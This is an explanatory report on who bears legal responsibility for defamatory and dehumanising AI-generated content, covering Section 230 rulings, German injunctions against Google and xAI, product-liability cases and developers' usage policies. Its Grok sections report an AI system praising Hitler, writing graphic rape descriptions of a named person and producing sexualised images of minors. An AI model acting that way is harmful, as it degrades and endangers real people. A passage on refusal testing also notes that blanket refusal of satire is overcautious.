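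An article in the Daily Journal answers the argument from training data with a comparison from the law professor Eugene Volokh. People also learn their words and patterns from others, but that does not excuse them when they assemble those into a libel. The comparison seems right for the false headline about the mayor, but it is less convincing for the detailed prompt, where the user supplied the false claim as well as the request.

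### Two rulings on the same day

The clearest decision on generative AI concerns scam advertisements. In *Bouck v. Meta*, investors said criminals had used Facebook and Instagram to lure them into a fraud involving Chinese penny stocks. The advertisers had allegedly used Advantage+ Creative, a Meta tool that generates extra text and images to make an advertiser's message more effective.

On 24 March 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg, a federal trial judge in California, refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. He accepted that the scammers had inspired the wording but said "that language is still the creation of Meta". One reading of the decision, given in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026) on Eric Goldman's blog, is that Section 230 covers a model's output only where it copies verbatim, and not anything new in it.

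The same judge dismissed a companion case, *Suddeth v. Meta*, that day. Its plaintiffs were people whose likenesses scammers had allegedly used for false endorsements in the same kind of advertisements. They complained that Meta's algorithms had promoted the advertisements, not that its AI had helped to write them. Seeborg held that the scammers alone had created the unlawful content and that Meta had provided neutral tools for spreading it.

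Under this reasoning, a company that generates a defamatory picture of the mayor could face a claim, but a company that distributes the picture to a million feeds could not. X's corporate group could be in both positions. If a user uploads a forged picture made elsewhere, X is an ordinary host. If Grok generates the picture on X, Section 230 may still cover hosting it but not creating it.

*Bouck* shows that a claimant may gain little by getting past Section 230. The investors had argued that Meta helped to make the false statements, and in June Seeborg dismissed their case because a federal statute bars state-law claims of that kind over securities. His March ruling does not bind other judges. It also took the investors' allegations as true, as judges must at that stage, so nobody proved what Meta's tool had written.

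Other courts may be moving the same way. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) reports that judges appear more reluctant to apply Section 230 to generative AI at the start of a case. In March 2026, three teenagers from Tennessee sued xAI, alleging that Grok had turned photographs of them into child sexual abuse material. Miller's *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits* (2026) says their case could test the law. The case is closer to the detailed prompt than to the false headline because a user asked for the images, but here the material itself is illegal.

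### Algorithms that promote hateful posts

Platforms seldom write dehumanising posts, but their algorithms can spread them, and appeals courts disagree about whether Section 230 covers algorithmic recommendations. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court in Philadelphia, allowed a mother to sue after TikTok recommended "Blackout Challenge" videos to her ten-year-old daughter, who died attempting the challenge. The Supreme Court had recently decided, in *Moody v. NetChoice*, that platforms make expressive choices of their own under the First Amendment when they arrange other people's posts. The Third Circuit reasoned that TikTok's recommendations were therefore its own speech, and that Section 230 protects platforms only for speech by others.

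The Fourth Circuit, based in Virginia, ruled the other way in *M.P. v. Meta* (2025). M.P. is the daughter of Clementa Pinckney, a pastor whom Dylann Roof murdered in 2015 along with eight other Black worshippers in a Charleston church. She alleged that Facebook's algorithm had helped to radicalise Roof by showing him racist material. The court held that choosing and arranging other people's posts is publishing, even when software does it, so Section 230 barred her claims.

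The Ninth Circuit case *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms* (2026) was brought by two Rohingya women from Myanmar, who sought at least $150 billion for a proposed class of victims. They alleged that Facebook's 2009 algorithm promoted hateful posts because angry users spent more time on the site, and that the likes and comments on those posts encouraged people to write more of them. They also said users could post in Burmese but report posts only in English.

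The judges dismissed the case in April. Facebook had given users the equivalent of a blank text box, and nothing in the complaint suggested that its algorithm treated posts against the Rohingya differently from other popular posts. The algorithm may have rewarded hatred, but it did not contribute to what made any particular post unlawful. In the EU, the same allegations would fall under the systemic-risk duties of a very large platform.

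All three judges added that their court's earlier decisions, which bound them, had stretched Section 230 too far. Judge Marsha Berzon, joined by Judge William Fletcher, would protect decisions to publish, alter or remove a post but not recommendations, and wants the court to follow *Anderson*. Judge Ryan Nelson thought personalised algorithms were a clearer case for liability than Facebook's older one. The women asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case. Curley (2026) reported in June, in *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling*, that Meta opposed the request.

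The dispute over recommendations also matters for AI tools. If arranging other people's posts can make the result a platform's own speech, it is hard to see how a paragraph written by the platform's model could be anyone else's. But a court could protect every recommendation, as the Fourth Circuit does, and still hold a developer responsible for text that no user wrote.

### A defence, not immunity from suit

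On 10 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit held in *California v. Meta* that Section 230 provides only a defence to liability, not the "immunity" that lawyers usually say it grants. The appeal came from thousands of lawsuits, some of them by state attorneys general, which allege among other things that Facebook and Instagram encourage addictive behaviour. A trial judge had ruled that Section 230 defeated some claims but not others, and Meta appealed at once.

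A party can normally appeal only after the trial court has finished with a case. Courts make an exception for some defendants who have a right not to face trial, because a later appeal would come too late to protect it. Meta claimed this right based on the statute's words "no cause of action may be brought". The judges read those words as overriding inconsistent state laws, and held that a right to avoid trial must normally be explicit. An appeals court in Denver had reached the same result in 2016.

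Trial judges can still dismiss a case at the outset under Section 230, as Seeborg did in *Suddeth*. But a company that loses that argument must now usually go through the exchange of evidence, and perhaps a trial, before an appeals court considers whether Section 230 should have ended the case. A trial judge can permit an earlier appeal, but the judge in the Meta litigation had already refused to do so once.

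Critics say this removes most of the law's value. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) cites a warning in *Roommates.com* that websites could suffer "death by ten thousand duck-bites" if they had to fight every doubtful claim. Cope's *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* (2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, argues that Meta can afford such lawsuits but small services cannot, so small services will remove users' speech to avoid being sued.

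The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which had supported the plaintiffs, welcomed the result. EPIC noted in *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can’t Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026) that the judges had avoided deciding which of the claims Section 230 covers.

AI developers have particular reason to worry, because whether a model "contributed materially" often depends on facts such as the prompt, the training and the filters. A judge may be unwilling to decide that question from the complaint alone. The mayor in the example could then demand records showing how the tool added the headline, long before any appeal. Many leading AI companies are based in California, where the Ninth Circuit's rulings bind federal trial judges.

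### State laws on election deepfakes

Section 230 also limits what states can require of platforms, because it overrides conflicting state laws. In *Kohls v. Bonta*, Christopher Kohls challenged two California laws from 2024. One required large platforms to remove or label certain deceptive election content, and the other applied to people who distributed such content. Kohls had made a parody advertisement in which an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice called her a "diversity hire". X and other companies joined the challenge.

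In August 2025 Judge John Mendez struck down both laws. He held that Section 230 overrode the platform law because that law would have made platforms responsible for what their users posted. He held that the law on distributors violated the First Amendment.

Minnesota's deepfake law has fared better against the Section 230 objection. FindLaw reports that the law exposes people who spread deceptive content about candidates to charges, not the platform, and that Judge Provinzino rejected X's Section 230 argument. States therefore seem to have more room to punish users than to make platforms police them, but a law aimed at users still has to survive the First Amendment. Neither state's law was written for images that nobody would mistake for real, such as a cartoon of rats.

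### Bills to change Section 230

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act in 2023. It would have removed Section 230 protection from claims that involve the use or provision of generative AI, according to American Action Forum's *Section 230 in the Era of Generative AI*. Critics said the bill would hold back American AI companies, and Senator Ted Cruz blocked it with an objection, Fortune (2025) reported. Both sides of the debate over whether Section 230 already covers AI output can cite the bill. Its sponsors described it as a clarification, but Henderson and colleagues observe that nobody would need such a bill if AI output were already plainly outside the law.

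A more drastic proposal, the U.S. Senate's *Sunset Section 230 Act* (2025), would repeal the protection for everyone two years after becoming law. Its ten sponsors come from both parties and include Lindsey Graham, who introduced it on 17 December 2025. Quiver Quantitative's *S. 3546*, a page that tracks the bill, lists no action since its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee that day. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

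The committee held a hearing on Section 230 on 18 March 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Lawmakers Appear Opposed to Full Section 230 Repeal* describes little support for full repeal. One witness, Brad Carson, argued that AI companies could already face lawsuits over what their systems generate. All the witnesses preferred narrower measures such as the Take It Down Act, a 2025 federal law against publishing intimate images without consent.

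These bills would affect platforms very differently. An exclusion for AI output could expose xAI to liability for a false headline that Grok added to a picture, but X would keep its usual defence if a user had made the same picture with another company's tool. Full repeal would remove both defences, so X could face liability for any false claim its users post, whether or not AI was involved.

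## Can a developer be sued for what its model produces?

Even where Section 230 does not protect a developer, the person suing still needs a claim that the law recognises. Lawyers have tried two main routes. One is to treat the output as the company's own statement and sue as they would sue a newspaper. The other is to treat the AI tool as a defective product and sue over its design. The first works best against false statements and the second when someone has suffered a physical injury, but dehumanising content, such as a cartoon of a mayor as a rat, usually involves neither.

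### Two German orders against AI companies

In January 2026, Google's autocomplete suggested adding "Betrugsmasche" ("scam") to the name of a Munich publisher's online shop. Anyone who accepted the suggestion saw an AI Overview, the summary Google's model writes for some searches. It began with "Yes" and described subscription traps, ignored letters and frequent changes of name. It also linked the publisher to unrelated companies. The first source it cited was a law firm's article that didn't mention the publisher.

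The publisher and its subsidiary complained to Google, which asked for more information three weeks later. On 28 May 2026 a regional court, LG München I (2026), issued an interim injunction banning Google from repeating most of the statements, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach.

German law lets people demand an end to an unlawful interference with their rights even if nobody was at fault. Search engines usually have to act only after someone reports an obvious violation, because they help users find what others have written. The court refused to extend this rule to AI Overviews because Google's model had answered in its own words and made accusations that appeared on none of the linked pages, and only Google could influence how the model worked. The Digital Services Act's hosting exemption therefore did not apply. The judges also worried that the publishers would otherwise lack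 protection, since they could not have sued the linked websites over accusations those sites had never made.

Google argued that readers could check the links. The court compared the overview to a magazine's front page, whose publisher can be liable for a false statement there even if the article inside corrects it. Google stood by its argument after the ruling, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026).

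LG Hamburg (2025) had already made a similar order against xAI in September 2025. Grok's account had replied to a user on X with a list of organisations that supposedly depended on state money, including the campaign group Campact. Campact denied receiving any, and xAI offered no evidence that it did. The court held that xAI had adopted the statement as its own by presenting it on Grok's account, even though a model had written it. The judges thought users might even trust the statement more because Grok's answers are described as based on facts.

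German law also protects people against some insulting opinions, which matters for content that degrades people without deceiving anyone. Judges normally weigh the harm to the target against the speaker's freedom of expression. The Munich court gave Google's freedom of expression little weight because the opinion came from an algorithm rather than a person's convictions.

If a voter asks a chatbot what the mayor is like and it answers with a picture of her as a rat, the developer would struggle, under the Munich reasoning, to defend the picture as free speech. If the voter had asked for that picture, though, it would express the voter's opinion, and a court would have to consider the voter's right to satire. Neither German case involved such a request.

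### Walters v. OpenAI

An American court was much less demanding of a developer in *Walters v. OpenAI*. A journalist, Fred Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving a gun-rights foundation. The summary falsely said that Mark Walters, a radio host, had been accused of embezzling the foundation's money. The ABA Journal reports that Riehl worked out within about an hour and a half that this was untrue and never published it. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation.

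In May 2025 a Georgia judge, Tracie Cason, ruled for OpenAI without a trial. Eric Goldman's blog's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* sets out her three grounds:

- **No statement of fact.** Riehl knew that ChatGPT could make things up and had seen warnings about it, so a reasonable reader in his position would not have taken the summary as fact.
- **No fault.** Walters argued that it was careless to release a system known to invent things. Cason replied that this would make developers liable for every error, however careful they had been. Walters was also a public figure, so he had to prove a knowing or reckless falsehood, as in *Hustler v. Falwell*.
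- **No damages.** Walters admitted that he had suffered no loss.

Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025) reports that Walters had compared OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who adds "I don't know if this is true or not" to every rumour. AEI, an American think tank, published the more favourable view that the outcome encourages developers to be open about their products' flaws. But as Eric Goldman's blog points out, nobody could win this kind of case if a general warning were always enough.

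The cases ended differently partly because their facts differed. Walters sought damages, which required proof of fault, while the German claimants sought an order to stop, which did not. The false summary about Walters reached one sceptical reader, while anyone searching for the Munich publisher could have seen Google's. An American court might therefore side with the mayor if voters believed an AI tool's false headline calling her a thief, but that would not help her against the depiction of her as a rat.

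### Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025

On 8 July 2025 Grok's account on X praised Adolf Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and linked people with Jewish surnames to hatred of white people. Elon Musk, who controls xAI, said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". Four days later xAI put more of the blame on itself, saying that an update, active for 16 hours, had made Grok echo extremist posts by X users. Grok's instructions during that time told it not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct" and to match the tone of the post it was answering.

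Some of Grok's worst replies went well beyond what users had asked for. One user asked a leading question about which 20th-century figure would best deal with a post celebrating deaths in the Texas floods, and Grok named Hitler. In other cases, users specified both the victim and the crime by asking for graphic descriptions of the rape of Will Stancil, a policy researcher in Minnesota, and Grok provided them.

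If a claimant has to prove fault, it matters whether the company's own settings or a user's request caused the output. When the settings caused it, the claimant can point to a particular decision, such as giving the model new instructions, and ask why nobody tested them properly. Walters could point only to the fact that ChatGPT sometimes makes mistakes. When a user asks for the content, the claimant has to argue that the company should have refused. That argument may be stronger if the tool refused similar requests before a change in settings.

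The Hamburg court's reasoning would make xAI responsible for both kinds of reply, because both appeared on Grok's account. It fits less well if a chatbot gives the same text to one user in private and that user posts it.

The posts about Jews in general also raise the question of who could sue. The Munich publishers could because the overviews named them. German courts have occasionally allowed claims by people who were not named. In 1979 the BGH let a man whose Jewish grandfather had been murdered at Auschwitz sue over posters that called the Holocaust a swindle. But that ruling rests on the history of the Holocaust, and a German Muslim could not rely on it to sue over a cartoon of rats leaving a mosque. Section 130 does protect groups, but a prosecutor would have to prove that someone at xAI acted with intent. In the United States, praising Hitler is lawful.

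### Garcia v. Character Technologies

In the leading American case on product liability for AI models, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which developed the Character.AI app, and Google, which she said had supplied technology for it. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer of Florida, had killed himself in 2024 after months of conversations with the app's chatbots, which play fictional characters.

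American courts don't usually treat words, images or ideas as products. If a film inspires a viewer to commit a crime, the victim can't sue the studio for making a defective film. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, a federal trial judge in Florida, separated what the chatbots wrote from how the company had designed the app. She held that the app was a product for claims about its design, such as Garcia's complaints that it did not check users' ages and gave them no way to exclude indecent content.

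Conway also found that the company could owe a duty of care, because it had created a foreseeable risk that it could control. The defendants argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbots' output, which users had a right to receive. She accepted that the defendants could rely on their users' rights, but said she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech.

FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* calls the judge's analysis cursory and notes that the First Amendment has defeated similar claims against other media for decades. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling, and it does not bind other judges.

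*Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, predicted that the decision would encourage more lawsuits, and more have followed. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI over his death, alleging among other things that ChatGPT's design was defective.

A lawsuit against xAI comes closer to dehumanising content. In January 2026 the writer Ashley St. Clair, who is Jewish, sued the company over sexualised images of her that Grok had made for X users, including one that showed her in a bikini covered in swastikas. She argued that Grok's design was unreasonably dangerous. But she has an advantage over most targets of political content, because the images sexualised an identifiable person.

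*Garcia* shows how hard it is to recover damages for an insult alone. Conway dismissed the mother's claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, partly because Florida law typically requires offensive physical contact. The surviving claims, including negligence and defective design, were based on her son's death.

If a model's output counts as the developer's own speech, someone can sue for defamation, but the developer can invoke the First Amendment. If the tool counts as a product, the free-speech defence may be weaker, but the claimant usually has to show a physical injury. A claim that an image generator should have refused to draw politicians as animals would probably face both obstacles, because that design choice concerns which political messages users may express.

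### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive states that software is a product, a point American courts still dispute. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. A tool already on sale can come under the rules if an update changes it substantially, which is likely to happen to most commercial AI tools before long.

Under the directive, an injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the developer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Courts can make the developer disclose evidence, and may presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes either too difficult to prove. A developer cannot reduce its liability to the victim because a third party, such as the user, also contributed to the damage.

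These rules would help victims a great deal, but only for three kinds of damage:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised damage to psychological health;
- damage to property, other than the defective product itself and property used only for professional purposes;
- destruction or corruption of data that is not used for professional purposes.

The directive's list of harms that can be compensated does not include insults to a person's dignity or contempt for a whole group. According to its preamble, privacy infringements and discrimination do not trigger liability by themselves. The preamble also does not count the content of digital files as a product, so a claimant would have to show that the image generator was defective, rather than the picture.

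If thousands of people share an AI-made video that shows a councillor as a cockroach, her humiliation alone gives her no claim under the directive. If she develops depression and a doctor diagnoses it, the directive covers that damage. She would still have to show that a safe image generator would have refused the request and that the video, rather than the other abuse she received, made her ill. The developer could reply that people expect to be able to use an image generator, like a pencil, to make unkind cartoons.

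Her neighbours who belong to the same minority would have no claim unless they too became ill. The directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which would rule out claims against the makers of some open-weight models.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims under national law. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had led to the system's output. This could have made a claim easier to prove where national law already protected dignity, as German law does, but it would not have made insults unlawful. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

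### A proposal to treat deepfake tools as defective

In *Deepfake Liability* (*North Carolina Law Review*, 2026), Gordon-Tapiero, Kaplan and Parchomovsky propose using American product liability law against the developers of image and video generators. They focus mainly on sexual deepfakes, and argue that a tool is defectively designed if it lets anyone instantly make sexual deepfakes of real people without leaving a trace.

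A developer could avoid liability through two safeguards. One is traceability, meaning that each sexual deepfake carries information, such as an account or internet address, that leads back to the user who made it. The other is keeping identifiable people out of sexual images, for example by letting users make such images only from written prompts and not from uploaded photographs. A developer that took reasonable precautions would not be liable even if someone got round them. The safeguards needed would depend on the context, and a request for an avocado-shaped armchair would need neither.

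Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues turn to developers because they think users are too hard to reach and Section 230 protects platforms. Developers profit from the tools and are best placed to change them. Judges made most of American product liability law, so they could extend it without waiting for legislators. Victims could claim compensation or, in serious cases, some or all of the profits the developer made from the unsafe tool.

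The proposal faces several objections, some of which the article itself discusses:

| Objection | Reply in *Deepfake Liability* |
|---|---|
| The user made the image, not the developer. | Someone who leaves a loaded gun in a playground is liable if a child fires it. |
| Courts rarely compensate emotional harm in product cases without a physical injury. | They set this limit to keep the number of claimants down, and here only the people depicted could sue. |
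| Users can remove watermarks, and programmers can strip safeguards out of open-source tools. | Small obstacles would still deter most casual users, and an open-source licence could forbid removing the safeguards. |

The gun comparison is the weakest of these replies when the output is political. A gun left in a playground has no legitimate use there, but a tool that can draw a politician as an animal can also be used for satire. The article also assumes that Section 230 does not protect developers, a question courts have not settled.

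The argument does not require deception. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues point out that a sexual deepfake can harm its victim even when everyone knows it is fake. The same could be true of the ape clip, which humiliated recognisable people without fooling anyone. In principle, a court could therefore extend the theory to degrading pictures of identifiable people.

Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues doubt that it would reach political deepfakes in practice. Political speech has the strongest First Amendment protection, and they expect courts to find that developers owe no duty of care over harm to democracy, because no particular person suffers it. The Obamas are identifiable, so the duty-of-care problem would not stop them, but the First Amendment probably would. If *Hustler v. Falwell* protects Xerias, it presumably also protects the company whose tool Xerias used.

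Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues hope that if developers build in safeguards against sexual deepfakes, political deepfakes may also become traceable, and viewers could more easily discover that they are fake. Showing that a picture is fake would do little if nobody believed it anyway. Tracing the user could matter more, because it might have identified the person behind Xerias's accounts.

But traceability would also expose satirists and dissidents. The US Supreme Court has protected anonymous campaign leaflets since 1995, and the European Commission's guidelines on marking AI-generated content advise against identifying creators. A developer that adopted traceability to avoid lawsuits over sexual images would therefore have good reasons to switch it off for political images.

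## What do the companies' own rules say?

American law protects most dehumanising political content, so a company's own rules are often the only ones that forbid it. The First Amendment restrains the government, so AI developers and platforms are free to ban a picture of a mayor as a rat. But their bans differ widely, and the companies usually try to pass the legal risk to the user through their terms of service.

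### Six developers' policies

The table compares OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), Meta's *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* and Midjourney's *Community Guidelines*. Midjourney offers only an image and video generator. The xAI row uses the rules for Grok that xAI now publishes under the name SpaceXSI (2026). Anthropic's policy took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes in companies' terms.

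| Company and date | Hate and dehumanisation | Political use | Real people | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, November 2026 | Bans harassment and hate-based violence | Bans campaigning and election interference | Bans defamation, and likenesses used without consent in ways that could confuse authenticity | Loss of access or other penalties; users can appeal |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Bans promoting hateful behaviour or discrimination | Bans false or misleading content about candidates, parties or voting | Bans humiliating or harassing individuals, and deceptive impersonation | Warning, limits, suspension or closure of the account |
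| Google, December 2024 | Bans hate speech | Bans misleading claims about democratic processes that are meant to deceive | Bans insults, harassment and deceptive impersonation | Notice, then restrictions for repeat violations; users can appeal |
| xAI, August 2026 | No specific rule | No specific rule | Bans defamatory or sexual depictions and deceptive impersonation | Suspension or closure of the account |
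| Meta, for Llama 3, undated | Bans harassment or abuse of individuals and groups | No specific rule, but bans disinformation | Bans defamatory images, and impersonation without consent | None in the policy, which gives an email address for reports |
| Midjourney, undated | Bans images that people may see as racist, homophobic or derogatory to a community | Bans images for campaigns or for influencing an election | Bans "offensive or inflammatory images of celebrities or public figures" | Warning, time-out or ban |

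Google and Midjourney clearly forbid a picture of rats in headscarves leaving a mosque, and Anthropic almost certainly does. OpenAI's list of prohibited uses has no general entry for hateful content, so the answer there may depend on whether the picture amounts to harassment or encourages violence. Adding the caption "Time for pest control" would make a violation much more likely.

xAI's policy does not mention hate at all, but it bans content that is illegal in the relevant jurisdiction. A German user who published the mosque picture would therefore probably break xAI's rules as well as section 130, while an American user would break neither. For this kind of content, xAI's policy adds little to the law.

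The picture of the mayor breaks Midjourney's rule on public figures, and a drawing of George Washington as an ass would have broken it too. Google's ban on content that facilitates "the insulting of others" would also cover most hostile cartoons, although Google may make exceptions for artistic work or where the public would benefit substantially. Anthropic forbids users to humiliate individuals. It expressly permits disclosed parody and satire only in its rule on impersonation, so it is unclear whether a satirist could rely on that here. xAI's policy seems to allow the picture, provided that it doesn't make a false claim about the mayor.

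Several of the companies' rules are stricter on insults to politicians than either American or German law. A company that enforced them literally would block a good deal of ordinary political satire, but looser enforcement would leave users guessing which insults it tolerates.

The bans on campaigning, by contrast, apply whether or not the content is degrading. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines campaigning as making or distributing messages at scale for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. A party would break the rule by generating 300 versions of the rat cartoon for voters, or 300 flattering portraits of its own candidate. A private person who made one rat cartoon probably would not. OpenAI lets campaigns use its tools to draft speeches and brainstorm slogans for a person to deliver, and says the limits give the public and governments time to adapt to AI.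 A campaign that OpenAI or Midjourney turned away could use a tool from a developer with no such ban, such as Google or xAI.

Companies can also change their policies whenever they like. OpenAI's changelog lists 14 revisions between February 2021 and October 2026, the earliest clarifying a ban on tools that write tweets and Instagram posts. In 2026 Meta cut the list of prohibited activities in its global terms for the Meta AI assistant from 14 to 8, according to the Somantix Ledger newsletter article *Meta Adjusts Global AI Terms*. The six deleted items matched practices that the EU AI Act bans, such as emotion recognition at work, and Meta may have kept them in its European terms.

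### From written rule to refusal

A policy against certain pictures has little effect unless the tool refuses to make them or the company punishes users who do. Many developers train their models to refuse what their policies forbid. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) reports that they commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains it to give answers like the better-rated ones. Meta said it had used this method on Llama 2 to reduce "hateful and harmful activities", among other risks.

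Companies also put automatic filters in front of their models, but these don't match the written rules exactly. Midjourney warns that a prompt its filter lets through may still be against the rules. Anthropic says that being blocked doesn't by itself mean a user has violated its policy.

Companies punish users after the event and can punish the wrong person. Before the 2024 election, video editor Justin Brown used Midjourney to make realistic pictures of politicians cheating on their wives. He wanted to warn people about AI-made blackmail, but Midjourney banned him, Futurism reported. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). It can ban accounts for breaking any of its terms, including its rules on which countries it serves, so the total is a poor measure of action against hateful content.

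### Do the tools refuse?

Early in 2024 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tried to make election disinformation with popular AI image generators. GZERO Media reported that it succeeded in 41% of its attempts overall and 65% of those with Midjourney. The pictures included Joe Biden ill in a hospital bed, Donald Trump in a jail cell and a box of ballots in a dumpster.

Within weeks Midjourney blocked images of both candidates. Its founder, David Holz, told users that he did not "really care about political speech" but didn't want to spend all his time policing it, according to PBS. GZERO's journalists then asked for a picture of Biden and Trump shaking hands, and the tool blocked the request. A block on politicians' names would also stop someone from drawing the Obamas as apes, but not from drawing rats leaving a mosque, because that request contains no names.

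In October 2024, Tech Brew's *Who should be responsible for stopping political deepfakes?* compared how three AI tools responded to a request for a picture of a presidential debate. Meta's assistant drew a clumsy cartoon, Microsoft's tool produced two figures who only vaguely resembled the candidates, and Grok made nearly photographic images of both. Less realistic images make a fake debate harder to believe, but a cartoon can still dehumanise someone, for example by showing a mayor as a rat.

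These results are from 2024, and the tools have changed a great deal since. The tests also measured whether tools would make believable fakes, so they can't show how often a tool would agree to portray people as animals. Newer tests have other limits. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) tested Grok's app, website and X account in January 2026 and rated the risk "Unacceptable", but that rating covers the whole product, including poor age checks, and doesn't include a refusal rate for political requests. According to Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards*, the company uses 600 prompts on candidates, voting and attempted misuse to test how well its models follow its election rules, but this is not an independent test.

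A test of whether an AI tool refuses dehumanising requests would also need to include legitimate requests and count how many the tool refused. Otherwise, a tool that refused every request to show politicians as animals would score 100%, even though it had turned away satirists and teachers along with bigots. Tests of election fakes mostly avoid this problem.

### Who pays under the terms of service?

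Since 15 January 2026, X's terms have treated both prompts and generated output as the user's content, according to CryptoSlate's *How the new X terms of service gives Grok permission to use*. X can therefore apply its content rules to a user for a picture that Grok generated. The clause may also help X's corporate group argue that Section 230 or the EU's hosting exemption applies, because both protect companies only for what others provide. But a contract between X and a user cannot settle that question for the person in the picture, who may never have agreed to it. The Hamburg court decided who was responsible for Grok's statement about Campact by looking at how xAI had presented it.

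OpenAI's terms for its advertising tools similarly disclaim responsibility for claims or losses from advertisements that its AI generates, and forbid advertisers to use anyone's likeness without permission.

Some contracts go further with an indemnity, a promise to cover another party's legal losses. Under Meta's terms for its Llama API, which lets other businesses build products on its models, customers must cover Meta for claims that arise from their apps, their content or their breaches of the law. Meta covers customers of its paid service if a court awards damages because the service, the training data or unmodified output infringed someone's intellectual property. ConductAtlas reproduces the clauses.

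Suppose a small company builds a meme app on this service. A user makes a picture of a councillor as a cockroach, with a caption falsely calling her a convicted thief, and she sues both companies for defamation. The app company would have to pay Meta's damages and reasonable legal fees as well as its own. Meta would owe it nothing, because defamation is not an intellectual property claim. If a photographer sued instead, because the output copied a portrait of the councillor, Meta would have to cover the damages.

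The indemnity does not stop the councillor from suing Meta, and Meta would bear the loss if the app company went bankrupt. But it still puts the risk of what the model writes on a small business, although Meta trained the model. ConductAtlas reports that under terms from August 2026, Meta's API customers must also meet any legal duty to label AI output.

### Musk's answer: blame the user

Elon Musk took the same position publicly in January 2026, when users were prompting Grok to undress people in photographs. He wrote that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it, as Lacsina reported in *Musk says users, not Grok, are liable*. X added that it would permanently ban offenders and cooperate with the police.

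This view has some merit, because the user chooses the victim and X has account records that could help investigators find the user.

But the comparison with uploading leaves out that Grok made the pictures itself from users' requests, and often posted them as well. Grok had also produced sexualised images of minors in apparent violation of xAI's own policy, according to Bloomberg Law's *Grok Makes Sexual Images of Kids as Users Test AI Guardrails* (2026). xAI had told users not to request such images, but Grok produced them when asked. The company restricted the tool within two weeks of that report, which suggests that it could have done so earlier.

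Governments acted before Musk gave his opinion. India's IT ministry accused X of a serious failure to prevent unlawful content and gave it 72 hours to report what action it had taken. French officials referred cases to prosecutors and called for action under the Digital Services Act. Lacsina also cites critics who argue that blaming users does not release a platform from its duty to design safer systems. Veronica Torres, a privacy lawyer at the identity-verification company Jumio, told Tech Brew in 2024 that the maker of a deepfake is most at fault but may be hard to identify, so the companies that distribute it should share responsibility.

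Musk's rule would do even less about dehumanising content, because it covers only illegal material. An American who asked Grok for a picture of rats in headscarves would have done nothing illegal, so under the rule nobody would be responsible for it.

### Licences for open-weight models

A developer can no longer refuse prompts or close accounts once people run its open-weight model on their own computers. Meta therefore put a usage policy in the licence for its Llama models. Meta requires anyone who uses Llama 3.2 to follow the policy, and the *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* takes the same approach.

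Such a licence can influence businesses, which have lawyers, care about their reputations and do not want to lose the right to use a model their product depends on. It gives Meta grounds to act against a company that openly sells an app for harassing people. A downloaded model also keeps Meta's safety training, so it may still refuse some requests, at least until somebody retrains it.

The licence does much less about a person who makes rat cartoons at home under a pseudonym. Meta can't see the prompts, so it relies on other people to report violations by email. They would first have to work out that a picture came from Llama. Even then, Meta would have to find the user and decide that a lawsuit was worth the cost. The councillor in the picture could not enforce the licence herself, because she is not a party to it.

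Meta has since released an open-weight model without these restrictions. It published Muse Glimmer on 10 August 2026 under Apache 2.0 (Hugging Face, *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer*, 2026), a standard open-source licence that does not restrict what people use the software for. In *Introducing Muse Glimmer* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison called this an improvement on the "janky" Llama licences. Many programmers agree, since unusual conditions create legal work for honest users and rarely stop dishonest ones. Muse Glimmer is mainly for tasks such as coding and document analysis, so it matters more as a precedent than as a source of hateful pictures.

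### Meta's platform rules

A platform's rules apply to any picture posted there, whatever tool made it. Meta's *Hateful Conduct* policy, which covers Facebook, Instagram and Threads, bans dehumanising comparisons, in words or pictures, that target people because of characteristics such as race, religion or sexual orientation. Its examples include comparing Black people to apes, Jewish people to rats and Muslims to pigs. The policy also protects migrants and asylum seekers from these comparisons, which it treats as among the most serious attacks.

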